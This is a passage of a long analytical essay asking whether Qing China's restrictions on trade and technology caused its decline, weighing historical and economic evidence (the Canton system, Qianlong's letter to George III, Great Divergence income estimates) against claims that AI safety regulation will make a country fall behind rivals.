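# Does careful technology regulation cause strategic decline? The case of Qing China and its lessons for AI

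## The claim about AI regulation and the late Qing in outline

The Qing dynasty ruled China from 1644 to 1912. Before 1800 it had the largest national economy in the world, and its armies had extended its borders far beyond those of the previous dynasty, the Ming (1368–1644). Industry and modern weapons then developed elsewhere. In the nineteenth century the Qing lost wars to Britain, France and Japan, gave up land to Russia and barely survived a rebellion at home.

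Writers on technology policy sometimes treat imperial China as a warning about artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is that China fell behind because its rulers restricted trade and new technology, so a country that regulates AI for safety will fall behind too. The historical claim and the claim about AI tend to come from different people. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that the American president played down the need for checks because he feared losing the lead over China. *I set no value on objects strange or ingenious* (Asia Times, 2025) draws the historical parallel with the Ming, whose government banned ocean shipping while Europeans built trading empires.

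### The Qing from 1644 to 1912

The Manchus, a people from China's north-eastern frontier, took the country from the Ming and kept most of the Ming system of government. No law limited the emperor's power. He ruled through a very small number of officials, chosen by written examinations in the Confucian classics. Brandt, Ma and Rawski (2014), in *From Divergence to Convergence*, cite a count for the 1880s of about 23,000 office-holders, 7,000 of them military officers, in a country of several hundred million people. The county magistrate, at the bottom of this hierarchy, often governed several hundred thousand people. Guangzhou, the southern port that Europeans called Canton, was about ninety days' travel from Beijing.

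The government was also poor. In the second half of the eighteenth century it collected about 4 grams of silver a year per person, compared with about 158 grams in England. England's total revenue was larger than the whole Qing empire's. By European standards the Qing had little state capacity, the term economic historians use for a government's ability to raise revenue, gather information and have its orders carried out.

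None of this stopped the empire from growing. The Association for Asian Studies estimates that the population rose from roughly 150 million to a little over 300 million over the eighteenth century. Farmers fed the extra people by farming more land more intensively, with little new technology. Qing armies fought long campaigns in the far west and crossed the Himalayas to subdue Nepal's Gurkhas. By the mid-nineteenth century the empire covered some 14 million square kilometres, according to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018).

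From 1757 the government confined European trade to Guangzhou under what is now called the Canton system. British merchants wanted wider access, and meanwhile found that Chinese customers would buy Indian opium. When silver began to flow out of China after centuries of flowing in, the court blamed opium and sent an official, Lin Zexu, to end the trade. Britain responded with the First Opium War (1839–42), which it won with a small expeditionary force. Under the Treaty of Nanking, China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British merchants and accepted something close to free trade. The late Qing is the period of seven decades from this war to the fall of the dynasty. Britain and France won a second war between 1856 and 1860, and Russia took advantage of it to take 600,000 square kilometres in the north-east.

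The worst blow came from inside China, in the Taiping Rebellion (1850–64). A professedly Christian movement led the rebellion, which killed 25 to 40 million of about 340 million people, according to an estimate published by the Association for Asian Studies. To win, the court let provincial leaders raise and arm their own forces and pay for them with a new tax on internal trade. Some of those armies never disbanded, and the provinces kept much of the tax revenue.

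Provincial officials then led the Self-Strengthening Movement (1861–95), which set up arsenals, shipyards, technical schools and modern enterprises. It concentrated on Western weapons and left most of the political system alone. In 1894–95 Japan, which educated Chinese had long regarded as a pupil, defeated China on land and at sea. China gave up Taiwan and paid a huge indemnity.

The defeat discredited the officials who had opposed reform, but they managed to block it for several more years. In 1898 the young Guangxu emperor backed a series of rapid reforms, and conservatives under his aunt, the Dowager Empress Cixi, crushed them. The conservatives then condoned the Boxer rebels' violence against foreigners, and an army from eight countries invaded. From 1901 the court announced reforms of the army, schools and government on Japanese lines, and in 1905 it ended the Confucian examinations.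 It also set up provincial assemblies. When soldiers mutinied at Wuchang in October 1911, those assemblies helped their provinces secede, and the dynasty fell within months.

### Falling behind in income and in arms

"China fell behind" can mean two different things, which did not happen at the same time.

The economic lag is a gap in output per head and in the technology that raises it. Historians call the opening of this gap the Great Divergence and still argue about when it happened. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, date it to around 1700, when the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, began a long decline while Britain grew. Total output is a poor measure of the gap. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, which Brandt and colleagues reproduce, China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 but only 49% as much per head as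 western Europe. By 1913 its output per head had fallen to 16% of western Europe's. Maddison's figures for early periods involve much guesswork, but historians agree that the gap was vast by the end of the Qing.

The military lag is a gap in weapons, training and organisation. In *Ways of War*, the historian Tonio Andrade argues that China matched or surpassed the West in war until well into the eighteenth century, and that its forces then decayed during nearly a century of relative peace. If both dates are right, China remained a military match for the West for some decades after its richest region had begun to slip economically.

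The two lags are connected, since a farming economy has to buy its steamships from an industrial one. But they need separate explanations, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other. A restriction on foreign merchants might have slowed the spread of machinery without affecting the quality of the army. A government could also buy good guns abroad, roughly as the Self-Strengthening officials tried to do, and stay poor.

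### Three versions of the claim

The claim about regulation comes in three strengths, and people slide between them, often within a single speech.

In its strongest form, the claim is that a country that regulates an important technology for safety is guaranteed to fall behind a rival that does not. Political speech tends towards this form. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

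A more modest version of the claim is that safety rules usually slow a country down somewhat, though good universities, cheap energy or luck may more than make up for it. Someone can believe this and still favour the rules, because a small delay may be worth accepting to avoid a disaster.

The weakest version of the claim is that safety rules can cause decline under certain conditions. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on American AI policy, says the answer depends on whether the rules would impede innovation and whether the American lead is large enough to absorb the delay. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead won by speed lasts, rules seriously slow innovation, and the extra speed makes the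 country safer on balance. He thinks all three conditions are false, but readers who disagree can still use them, since evidence could settle each one.

The conditional version of the claim is hard to reject outright, because almost any rule could ruin a country if it were strict enough and its rivals were close enough behind. The policy question is whether those conditions hold, and citing the Qing does not by itself answer it.

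### Regulation, bans and failure to adopt

The parallel with China also depends on treating three different things as one.

Safety regulation means rules meant to prevent serious harm from a technology, such as requirements for testing, disclosure or licensing, or limits on release. The technology normally stays in use. One example is a law that requires a company to test an AI model for dangerous abilities before selling it.

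A ban can also be meant to protect political order, when a ruler fears what the technology, or the foreigners who bring it, will do to his own position. For example, Koyama and colleagues explain that the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers until 1868, outlawed Christianity and forbade Japanese ships to travel abroad because they feared foreign influence, not because they wanted to make ships safer.

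In a failure to adopt, the government or its merchants want the technology and no rule forbids it, but they lack the money, skill or organisation to get it working. The Fuzhou Shipyard, one of the larger Self-Strengthening projects, had this problem because China had no central system of public finance and the yard depended on improvised local funding. Solving it requires a more active state, which is nearly the opposite of what those who warn against regulation recommend.

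Motives in real cases can be mixed. China's first working railway, the 14.5-kilometre Wusong line, was dismantled in 1877 amid unrest among local people, many of whom were suspicious of railways and telegraphs. Popular fear and official weakness both played a part, and perhaps some concern for order did too. It would be a stretch to call this safety regulation, though a defender of the parallel could fairly reply that the country was left without a railway whatever the motive. That reply has some force as an argument that prohibitions do damage, but much less as an argument against rules that let a technology go ahead after a test.

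### Five conditions for the Qing parallel

For the Qing to support any version of the claim, five things would have to be true:

1. The Qing state restricted trade, foreign knowledge or new technology.
2. Officials enforced the restrictions.
3. The restrictions came before the lag.
4. They covered the technologies that mattered for income or for war.
5. Without them, China would have kept up.

The easy part of the claim is showing that the Qing imposed restrictions. The Canton system existed, and Brandt and colleagues record that during Self-Strengthening the government prohibited railways and confined steamships to the Yangzi and other major rivers.

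A single magistrate in Qing China might govern several hundred thousand people, so edicts were not necessarily enforced. An edict in the archives shows what the court wanted, but historians have to find out case by case whether merchants and artisans obeyed.

Some of the best-known examples came too late to explain the start of China's economic lag. The prohibition on railways dates from the second half of the nineteenth century, after China had fallen behind in income and arms, so it could explain why China was slow to catch up but not why it fell behind. The Canton system dates from 1757. If Broadberry and Zhai's dating is right, that is half a century too late to have started the economic divergence, though early enough to have played some part in the military one. The older sea bans, which the Ming and early Qing imposed on private maritime trade and travel and lifted several times, fit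 the economic timing better.

A restriction can be strict and still not cover the activity that matters. The Canton system applied to European traders, while trade with Asian partners went through other ports. Anyone linking the system to steam engines or artillery has to argue that the merchants it confined would otherwise have brought in the relevant knowledge, and that Chinese craftsmen and officials would have used it.

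The last condition is the hardest to test, because it concerns a China that never existed. The closest test is the period from about 1870 to 1910, after the treaties had opened the country to foreign trade, investment and engineering and the Taiping war had ended. Brandt and colleagues find no sign of faster growth in those decades, and they take this as evidence that deeper institutions were holding China back. The test is imperfect, since the ban on railways covered part of this period and officials often harassed people who tried to set up modern factories, but removing a large share of the barriers to trade did not produce a boom. The economist Dwight Perkins, whom they quote, concluded that the imperial government obstructed industry more by neglect than by harmful action, and that the useful steps it took were "few and feeble".

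If the first four conditions hold and the fifth fails, the Qing restricted technology but would have fallen behind even without the restrictions. The history would then not be evidence for the guarantee, the tendency or the conditional claim.

### What a single case can prove

One country that regulated technology and kept up would be enough to refute the claim that regulation guarantees falling behind. Qing China as a whole did fall behind, but a shorter stretch of its history might be a counterexample. Early Qing rulers imposed sea bans in the seventeenth century, and Broadberry and Zhai estimate that the Yangzi Delta stayed ahead of Britain in output per head until the very end of that century. However, incomes in the Delta rose then partly because wars had killed many people and left more land for the survivors, which weakens the example. A defender of the claim can also answer that the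 damage took time to appear. But "will fall behind eventually" is a much looser prediction, and it would be hard for any history to contradict it, since few countries have ever led for good.

The claim is harder to support than to refute. Even if all five conditions were true of the Qing, that would show only that restriction caused decline once, in a poor agrarian empire with a tiny government, and not how often this happens elsewhere. Establishing a tendency requires evidence from many countries, including ones that regulated heavily and prospered, and people looking for a warning have little reason to collect those cases.

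Another problem is that the late Qing faced naval powers on the coast, Russia on the land frontier, a civil war that killed tens of millions, worsening drought and a shortage of government money, all at once. With only one case, no statistical method can separate the effect of trade rules from the effect of everything else. Historians get around this partly by comparing China with Japan, which met the same Western powers at about the same time, and partly by tracing, step by step, which rule stopped which person from building what. Each step can be checked against the AI industry, though a single case could never establish a general law.

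## The view that restriction caused China's decline

On the restriction view, China fell behind mainly because its rulers banned or limited trade, foreign knowledge and new technology. This is probably the best-known explanation of Chinese decline outside universities, and it gives opponents of AI regulation their closest parallel. Serious economic historians have defended versions of it.

### The argument in the AI debate

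In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay against AI safety regulation. He called the fear of AI a moral panic and wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He argued that sincere reformers demand rules, which established companies then shape to keep competitors out. His example was American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, when campaigners wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail" but those banks ended up much larger. He wanted the West to spread AI through its economy as fast as possible. His historical model was Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union, and he did not mention the Ming or the Qing.

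Bringing up China seems to be effective in Washington. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, reported that Andreessen's conversations there change once China comes up. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen's firm, said "We must win" in Semafor's *The US 'must win' the AI race with China* (2025).

President Donald Trump made the same case in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump answered the next day that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but Superville and Tang noted that he gave no specifics and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", according to Roytburg's *Trump calls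 AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). On 21 September he repeated his slogan on social media, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026).

The next day Trump told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Kovac 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He likened people who warn about AI to people who warn about global warming (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He made no comparison to a Chinese dynasty.

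Amodei accepts part of the premise. According to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), he wants democracies to slow down only as much as they can while keeping their lead over China. His dispute with Trump is therefore partly about how much of a slowdown that allows.

Two essays do make the historical parallel explicit, and both rely mainly on the Ming. An article on the website Human Progress uses the parallel to argue against the pause in AI development that Elon Musk and thousands of others called for in 2023. In its account, the Song dynasty (960–1279) led the world in technology and grew rich on overseas trade until the Mongols conquered it. When the Ming took power in 1368, their leaders blamed the conquest on the openness of Song society. They imposed dress codes and examinations that rewarded orthodoxy, restricted private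 sea trade, and destroyed the great fleet of Admiral Zheng He. Europeans meanwhile built up their navies, and Britain later used its own to defeat China in the Opium Wars. The writer warns that an AI pause could similarly set the United States back by decades.

The other essay is a 2025 piece by the economics writer Noah Smith, republished by Asia Times, in which he returns to a comparison between America and the Ming that he made in 2015. He also describes the Qing as an "even more stagnant and isolationist" successor whose emperor scorned British inventions. Smith cites a poll in which Americans were among the most negative people in the world about AI and the Chinese among the most positive. But he worries most about batteries, electric motors and drones, and he mainly blames Congress for cutting the subsidies that support them. He also criticises local opposition and contracting rules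 that held up power lines and car chargers, but none of these is a safety rule. In most of the essay, he argues for a more active government.

Smith also concedes that sweeping historical analogies are "overwrought and rarely useful", and in a note he calls this one "more rhetorical than real", because industrial societies change within decades and farming empires took centuries. His use of the historian Mark Elvin's phrase "high-level equilibrium trap" for the complacency of a country that believes it is in a golden age is misleading. Elvin's explanation doesn't depend on complacency or restriction. He argued that Chinese farming had become so efficient, and labour so cheap, that labour-saving machines were unprofitable.

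Both writers understate how much the choice of dynasty matters. The Ming fell almost two centuries before the First Opium War, so a Ming decision can explain a Qing defeat only if later rulers kept it, repeated it or could not undo its effects. Anyone who uses the Ming as a warning has to show that one of these happened.

### From stability to defeat

In a careful version of the restriction view, emperors limited trade and travel because they governed many people through few officials and had more to fear from disorder than to gain from growth. Foreign merchants might side with pirates or rebels, and rich coastal traders might acquire power that no official controlled. Restrictions guarded against these dangers and took away little that emperors valued. An emperor could impose them without disliking technology, as long as he cared more about order.

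The size of the empire made this caution far more damaging than it would have been in a small country. Columbus took his plan for an Atlantic voyage to the king of Portugal, who turned him down, and then to the Spanish monarchs, who paid for it. A Chinese captain or inventor who displeased the court had no other ruler to turn to. Many European rulers were just as suspicious of novelty, but none of them could stop it everywhere, and when they tried, their neighbours benefited.

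The harm from restriction went unnoticed for a long time, because people did not miss machines that had never been built and a rich farming country could feed itself without them. Meanwhile, European states copied one another's ships, guns and eventually factories, because a state that failed to keep up risked conquest. When British steamships reached the Chinese coast in 1840, the Qing had to learn in a few years what their enemies had developed over generations.

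One strength of this account is that it explains how China could invent gunpowder and the compass and later lose its lead, and how rulers could behave sensibly at every step and still do great damage. It also explains why the warning appeals to people who worry about AI rules. On this account, each restriction looks acceptable when a government adopts it, and by the time the harm is obvious, a rival may be too far ahead to catch.

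The claim that innovators had nowhere else to go is open to challenge. Tonio Andrade, whose military history was cited earlier, told China Focus in *Sensationalized Seclusion?* that Chinese history includes many periods of fierce rivalry between states. The gun emerged during one of them, when the Song were fighting powerful neighbours. The simplest version of the story, in which China was always unified and static, is therefore wrong. The restriction view can still hold, since it needs a single dominant court only under the Ming and Qing. But the lack of rivals could then also explain the decline, because a dynasty with no serious rival might stop improving its weapons without banning anything.

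### Why rulers would block new technology

Scholars have supported the restriction view better than the essayists have. David Landes, an economic historian at Harvard, argued in *The Wealth and Poverty of Nations* (1998) that the Chinese state was always interfering with private business. In his account, officials took over profitable trades, banned others, demanded bribes and made it dangerous to become visibly rich, and they were especially hard on sea trade. Landes also argued that educated Chinese were too sure of their own superiority to learn from Europeans.

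Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, argues that societies resist useful inventions because every important technology hurts someone, such as a craftsman whose skill loses its value or an official whose authority rests on the old order. The losers know who they are and organise, while most of the people who would gain do not yet know it. Inventive periods therefore tend to be short unless something overrules the losers, as competition between states did in Europe. Mokyr's account of China in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) only half supports the restriction view, because it emphasises that the state withdrew its support for new technology, which is different from banning it. In his account, earlier Chinese governments had promoted new crops, tools and water projects themselves, but later ones lost interest and no private sponsors replaced them.

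Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson formally modeled why rulers might block technology that threatens their power in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). In the model, a ruler knows that new technology will make the country richer and give him more to tax, but it may also strengthen people who could replace him. To use invented numbers, a ruler might collect 100 a year and have a 95% chance of keeping power if nothing changes, while a new technology would raise his income to 120 but lower that chance to 70%. His expected income is 95 if he blocks the technology (0.95 × 100) and 84 if he allows it (0.7 × 120), so he blocks it even though the country would gain from it.

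A foreign threat can change the ruler's best choice. If staying backward invites invasion, so that a ruler who blocks the technology has only a 60% chance of survival, blocking is worth 60 and he does better to allow it. The model also predicts that completely secure rulers have little reason to block anything, and that rulers who face strong political competition risk losing power if they do. Blocking is most likely in between, when a ruler has few open competitors but could still lose his position. Acemoglu and Robinson applied the same reasoning to China in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), arguing that Ming and Qing emperors opposed overseas trade because they feared newly rich merchants would cause instability.

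The theory fits the Qing in some ways, since the Manchus were a small conquering minority with good reason to fear their subjects. But it also predicts that the court would stop blocking new technology after 1842, when the foreign threat became unmistakable. The Self-Strengthening Movement fits that prediction, but the long resistance to railways does not. A defender of the theory could reply that the internal threat grew in the same period, because the Taiping war left provincial leaders with their own armies, and that the dynasty might reasonably have feared both threats.

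Andreessen's story about the banks is a version of this theory with companies in place of emperors. The theory is a reason to suspect rules that protect the people who write them, but it gives no particular reason to expect decline from a rule that constrains the most powerful companies and is meant to prevent accidents, because such a rule lacks the self-protective motive that the theory depends on.

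### How the lesson is taught in China

China has its own version of the restriction view, and far more people know it than have read Landes. Chinese students learn that the late Qing government closed the country, missed the industrial revolution and was defeated and humiliated by the Europeans and Japanese. The American magazine Asterisk traces the view's slogan, "those who fall behind get beaten", to a 1931 remark by Stalin that Mao Zedong adapted in 1956. Official policy also reflects the slogan, and Chinese leaders have not seen slowing development as a serious option.

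This memory affects attitudes to AI. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* found that Chinese people associate the technology with a choice between mastering it and being at the mercy of those who do. This makes the polls Smith relies on harder to interpret. Asterisk cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index showing that more than 85% of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45% of Americans. But the Asterisk article argues that a questionnaire cannot distinguish enthusiasm from the fear of missing out. More than 24 million workers had lost their state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, and many Chinese people concluded from those years that anyone who fails to adapt will get no help.

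The Chinese government and American opponents of regulation draw nearly opposite lessons from much the same story of Qing decline. In the Chinese account, the Qing failed because they were closed to foreign knowledge and too weak to defend the country, and the remedy is a strong state that directs technology. Developers in China must submit AI models to regulators for assessment before release and watermark AI-generated content, and some experts quoted by openDemocracy consider these the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world. In the first half of 2025, China issued as many national AI requirements as in the previous three years.

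### The dispute over the "closed door" in 2022

In June 2022 a research group at the Chinese Academy of History, a government body, challenged the textbook account. The group argued that the phrase usually translated as "closed country" (*biguan suoguo*) reflected a Western view and did not objectively describe Ming and Qing policy. It preferred the term "self-restriction", arguing that the dynasties had limited contact to protect the country and that this had delayed Western colonial expansion to some extent without stopping trade or cultural exchange. But the group conceded that the policy led to "passive defence and disregard of advanced Western technology", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's zero-Covid rules spark social media storm*.

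The article drew little notice until late summer, when it spread on social media. China still had strict Covid lockdowns and had not fully reopened its borders, and many readers took the article as a defence of present-day isolation. Users of the Chinese social media platform Weibo accused the group of trying to "reverse history". Hu Xijin, former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, defended the article and said that nobody should read it as a retreat from China's opening to the world. Shi Yinhong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, called the idea of self-restriction immature. He thought 150 years of history had shown that China needed to open up and reform while staying independent. Caixin's *Defense of China's Centuries of Isolationist Policies Sparks Debate* (2022) noted that historians had long treated isolation as a major reason for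 the country's relative decline.

Andrade agrees with part of the group's argument for different reasons. He doubts that China was ever truly closed, and in the China Focus interview he traced much of the "closed China" idea to Britain. British embassies in 1793 and 1816 got nothing they had asked for, and their members blamed Chinese arrogance and xenophobia. Later writers repeated the charge. But Andrade describes the Ming sea ban as mainly a response to Japanese piracy, which undercuts the claim that restriction was a defence against Western colonisers, at least for the Ming.

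He did see a resemblance between the Covid lockdowns and two episodes of real closure, the Ming shutdown of sea traffic and the early Qing evacuation of the coast. In the 1660s, the Qing moved the population of several coastal regions about 20 miles inland to starve out an enemy based in Taiwan, which caused great suffering. In both cases the government was fighting an identifiable enemy, so they are poor examples of hostility to innovation, though they hurt merchants whatever the motive.

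The Weibo argument was largely about lockdowns, so it is weak evidence about the Ming or the Qing. The research group's concession is more useful because the group set out to defend the restrictions, yet accepted that the policy went along with indifference to Western technology. This leaves open whether the restrictions caused the indifference.

### Qianlong's letter to George III

The favourite evidence for the restriction view is a letter from the Qianlong emperor, who reigned from 1736 to 1796. In 1793 Lord Macartney led the first of those two British embassies to China, bringing gifts intended to impress the court. In *Letter to George III*, Qianlong credited the king with a "humble desire to partake of the benefits of our civilisation". He wrote that he set no value on "objects strange or ingenious" and had no use for British manufactures. The usual reading is that a complacent ruler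 saw the products of the industrial revolution and dismissed them. Columbia University's classroom handout *Qianlong's Letter to George III* (1997) introduces the letter by explaining the dynasty's Confucian belief in self-sufficiency.

Historians have been revising this story since the 1990s, as The China Project's *Lord Macartney, China, and the convenient lies of history* recounts. The most direct challenge is *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III* by the Oxford historian Henrietta Harrison (2017), which draws on more than 600 Qing documents about the embassy that Chinese archivists published in 1996. The early documents deal mostly with travel arrangements and gifts, but the tone changed when officials translated Macartney's list of requests. Britain wanted a permanent ambassador in Beijing, more trading ports, lower taxes, an island off the coast near Ningbo and some land near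 Guangzhou. The emperor discarded a routine reply that his officials had drafted and had them write a new one refusing each request. The famous sentence comes from the new letter's opening remarks, where he played down the British gifts and stressed his own generosity. The letter does not mention Macartney's reluctance to kowtow, which many later writers took to be the cause of the refusal.

Shortly before the embassy left Beijing, the court sent a very different letter to the governors of the coastal provinces. The emperor warned them that "England is stronger and fiercer than the other countries in the Western Ocean" and might cause trouble after the refusal. He told them to strengthen their forts and keep the British from occupying islands. He also ordered the customs office in Guangdong, the province around Guangzhou, to stop its clerks extorting money from foreign merchants and not to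 raise duties even slightly, so that Britain would have no excuse to attack. These orders suggest that the emperor did notice British power. The court also seems to have been interested in Western science. Qianlong's grandfather, the Kangxi emperor, had studied Euclid with Jesuit tutors, and Qianlong owned a huge collection of European clockwork and astronomical instruments.

Harrison also explains how one sentence came to represent the whole encounter. Hardly anyone knew the letter before the dynasty fell, and an English translation of 1896 attracted little response. Then in 1914 Edmund Backhouse and J. O. P. Bland printed it in a racy bestseller about the Qing court. Bertrand Russell quoted it in 1922, and Western readers mostly found it funny. In 1928 Chinese archivists, working under a new republic that wanted to discredit the old dynasty, published 47 of the embassy documents. The archivists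 included three of the eight documents that discussed the kowtow and ended with the letter to George III. They left out the order to the governors, although they had access to it. The American historian John K. Fairbank relied on such published collections. His 1954 textbook with Deng Siyu, *China's Response to the West*, printed a shortened letter without the main British demands, and generations of students learned the story from it.

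Qianlong's letter is still some evidence of restriction, since he did refuse to relax the Canton system. His motive was security, and his suspicions proved justified when Britain took Hong Kong by force half a century later. Andrade contrasts the British failure with a Dutch embassy of 1794–95, which both sides judged a success because the Dutch followed the court's ceremonies. The Dutch embassy is good evidence that the Qing would receive Europeans but weaker evidence that they were open to trade, because the ambassador had orders to raise commercial matters only if doing so did not endanger the ceremonial purpose of the visit.

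The documents cannot show that a friendlier answer would have brought British technology into China. Macartney asked for territory and trading rights, and even if China had granted them, it would still have needed people willing and able to copy the machines. The emperor's military orders suggest a different weakness. They deal with forts, islands, displays of troops and customs duties. In the orders Harrison quotes, the emperor never tells officials to study or buy British weapons, although British visitors who watched Qing soldiers on parade thought poorly of their artillery.

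## The view that the economy diverged because of energy, markets and knowledge

Many economic historians explain the Great Divergence by coal, farmland, wages, credit, and how people in Europe and China produced and shared knowledge, and they give state bans little role. If they are right, China would probably have fallen behind even if Qianlong had granted everything Macartney asked for.

### Coal and the New World

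The debate takes its name from *The Great Divergence* (2000) by the American historian Kenneth Pomeranz. Most Western economic historians before him thought Europe had been pulling ahead for centuries. Pomeranz objected that they were comparing small, rich countries with the whole Chinese empire. He instead compared England with the Yangzi Delta, the area around modern Shanghai, and argued that until the late eighteenth century people in the two places lived about as long and consumed about as much. He also thought Chinese markets for land and labour were at least as free as European ones.

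In his account, both regions were running short of land. Before people burned much coal, their food, firewood, timber and fibre for cloth all had to be grown, so producing more of one left less land for the others. The Delta bought rice and timber from poorer provinces upriver. As the population of those provinces grew and people there began to weave their own cloth, they had less rice and timber to sell.

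Britain escaped this limit with coal and with land in the Americas. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that by about 1815, replacing British coal with firewood would have taken some 15 million acres of woodland. British coal lay close to ports and craftsmen, and the mines tended to flood, so mine owners had a use for early steam pumps. The pumps wasted a lot of fuel, but fuel was almost free at the mines, and engineers had decades to improve the design. China's largest deposits were in the north-west, far from the Delta. The mines there were dry and prone to fires, so miners needed ventilation more than pumps.

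Pomeranz calculated that by 1830 Britain would have needed about 23 million acres of pasture to replace cotton grown on American land with wool. Enslaved people grew most of that cotton. Governments played a part in this account, since European states conquered and defended the colonies. But relaxing China's trade rules would not have changed where its coal was.

### Reconstructing incomes

The economic historian Stephen Broadberry wrote that Pomeranz had backed a claim about quantities with "surprisingly little data". He was replying to the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who still dated the gap to after 1800. Since 2000, researchers have tried to supply the missing data.

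Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, start from an estimate of China's output in 1840, when farming made up 66% of it, and work backwards sector by sector. They estimate farm output from cultivated land and grain yields, and industrial output from population and the share of people living in towns. They then divide total output by population, which gives about $600 per head in 1840 in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for differences in prices. For the Delta they multiply the national figure by 1.75, a ratio from a comparison of the Delta with the Netherlands in the 1820s.

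The fixed ratio is an obvious weak point. Broadberry and Guan (2023) tested it with regional data in *Regional Variation of GDP per Head within China, 1080-1850*. They found that the Delta was 64–67% richer than China as a whole at three of their four Ming and Qing dates and 52% richer in the late Ming, which is reasonably close to 75%. However, they had to assume that Delta farmers had the same land and yields as farmers in the surrounding region, so the Delta's lead over that region in their figures comes entirely from its larger share of town-dwellers.

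Solar (2021), in *China's GDP*, found a worse problem in the first version of the series, which implied that the early Ming government accounted for more than 35% of the economy. Governments in peacetime Europe rarely passed 10%. Broadberry and colleagues accepted the criticism and cut their Ming figures by about 14% on average, but their Qing figures by only about 2%. Solar's own recalculation gives lower figures than their revision.

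The table shows output per head as a percentage of Britain's. The higher estimate uses the corrected series of Broadberry and colleagues, and the lower one uses Solar's. Both use the same British figures and the 1.75 ratio.

| Year | All China, higher estimate | All China, lower estimate | Yangzi Delta, higher estimate | Yangzi Delta, lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 73% | 57% | 128% | 100% |
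| 1600 | 74% | 59% | 129% | 103% |
| 1700 | 66% | 56% | 115% | 98% |
| 1800 | 31% | 28% | 55% | 48% |

On either estimate, the Delta was roughly level with Britain or ahead of it in 1700, and about half as rich a century later. China as a whole was well behind throughout, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of region. It also depends on the choice of European country, since the Netherlands was much richer than Britain in 1600, and on Solar's figures the Delta was already about 40% behind the Dutch by then. According to Broadberry and Zhai, Pomeranz has since accepted that the gap opened in the eighteenth century.

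The gap opened from both sides. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that British output per head grew by 0.34% a year from the 1690s to the 1830s, while the Delta's shrank by 0.23% a year from the 1690s to the 1840s. They then split each figure into the part that came from having more or less to work with and the part that came from using it better or worse, which economists call total factor productivity. For the Delta, they give education, equipment and land per head a weight of 0.2 each:

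0.2 × (0.06 − 0.23 − 0.33) = −0.10

Subtracting this from −0.23 leaves −0.13% a year for productivity. In Britain, productivity accounted for almost all the growth, 0.31 of the 0.34. The British result is fairly reliable, but the Chinese one is very uncertain. Broadberry and Zhai have no direct record of Chinese equipment, so they assume that it grew at the same rate as output, and they use the number of book titles to estimate education. Any error in these guesses affects the productivity figure. The fall in land per head is easier to believe, because the population recovered from the seventeenth-century wars much faster than farmers could clear new fields.

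Wages are a second measure. In *Wages, Prices, and Living Standards in China, 1738–1925*, Robert Allen and colleagues (2011) compared an unskilled labourer's yearly pay with the cost of the cheapest diet and goods that would keep a family alive. They found that in the eighteenth century labourers in Chinese cities lived about as well as those in poorer parts of Europe, and far worse than those in London or Amsterdam. The gap already existed when the series begins in 1738, so the data cannot show when it opened.

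Kent Deng and Patrick O'Brien of the London School of Economics doubt that Chinese records can support either measure. In *How Well Did Facts Travel to Support Protracted Debate on the History* (2017), they point out that the imperial state never seriously tried to measure grain output and never standardised the *mu*, the unit of land. Dwight Perkins's influential study of Chinese farming therefore assumed that output stayed around 286 kilograms of unhusked rice per person. Maddison's figures for the Ming and Qing rest on Perkins, so it is no surprise that they show stable incomes. The wage data are also weak, because even in the 1890s only 5–10% of Chinese workers lived on wages. Many recorded rates look like official pay scales, and most of the recently found ones would not have bought enough rice to live on, presumably because employers also provided food and lodging.

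Their alternative converts what Delta families earned from farming and weaving into calories and compares it with what English labourers could buy. It suggests that China was already doing worse than western Europe in the early seventeenth century. Pomeranz accepted the method but doubted their figures for land per worker. Solar also allows for an earlier date, because the peak in Chinese incomes around 1700 depends on a low population estimate for a period without reliable counts. Without the peak, he thinks, a slower divergence may have begun in the fifteenth or sixteenth century. Apart from Goldstone's, the doubts about the data mostly point to an earlier start.

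If the economies began to diverge around 1700, two of the causes Pomeranz proposes came too late to start the gap. Large shipments of American cotton began only in the 1790s, and steam engines did little work outside mines before then. Cotton and steam together still help explain why the gap became so wide. Coal fits an early start better, since Londoners were already heating their homes with it in the seventeenth century.

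### Farms, wages and credit

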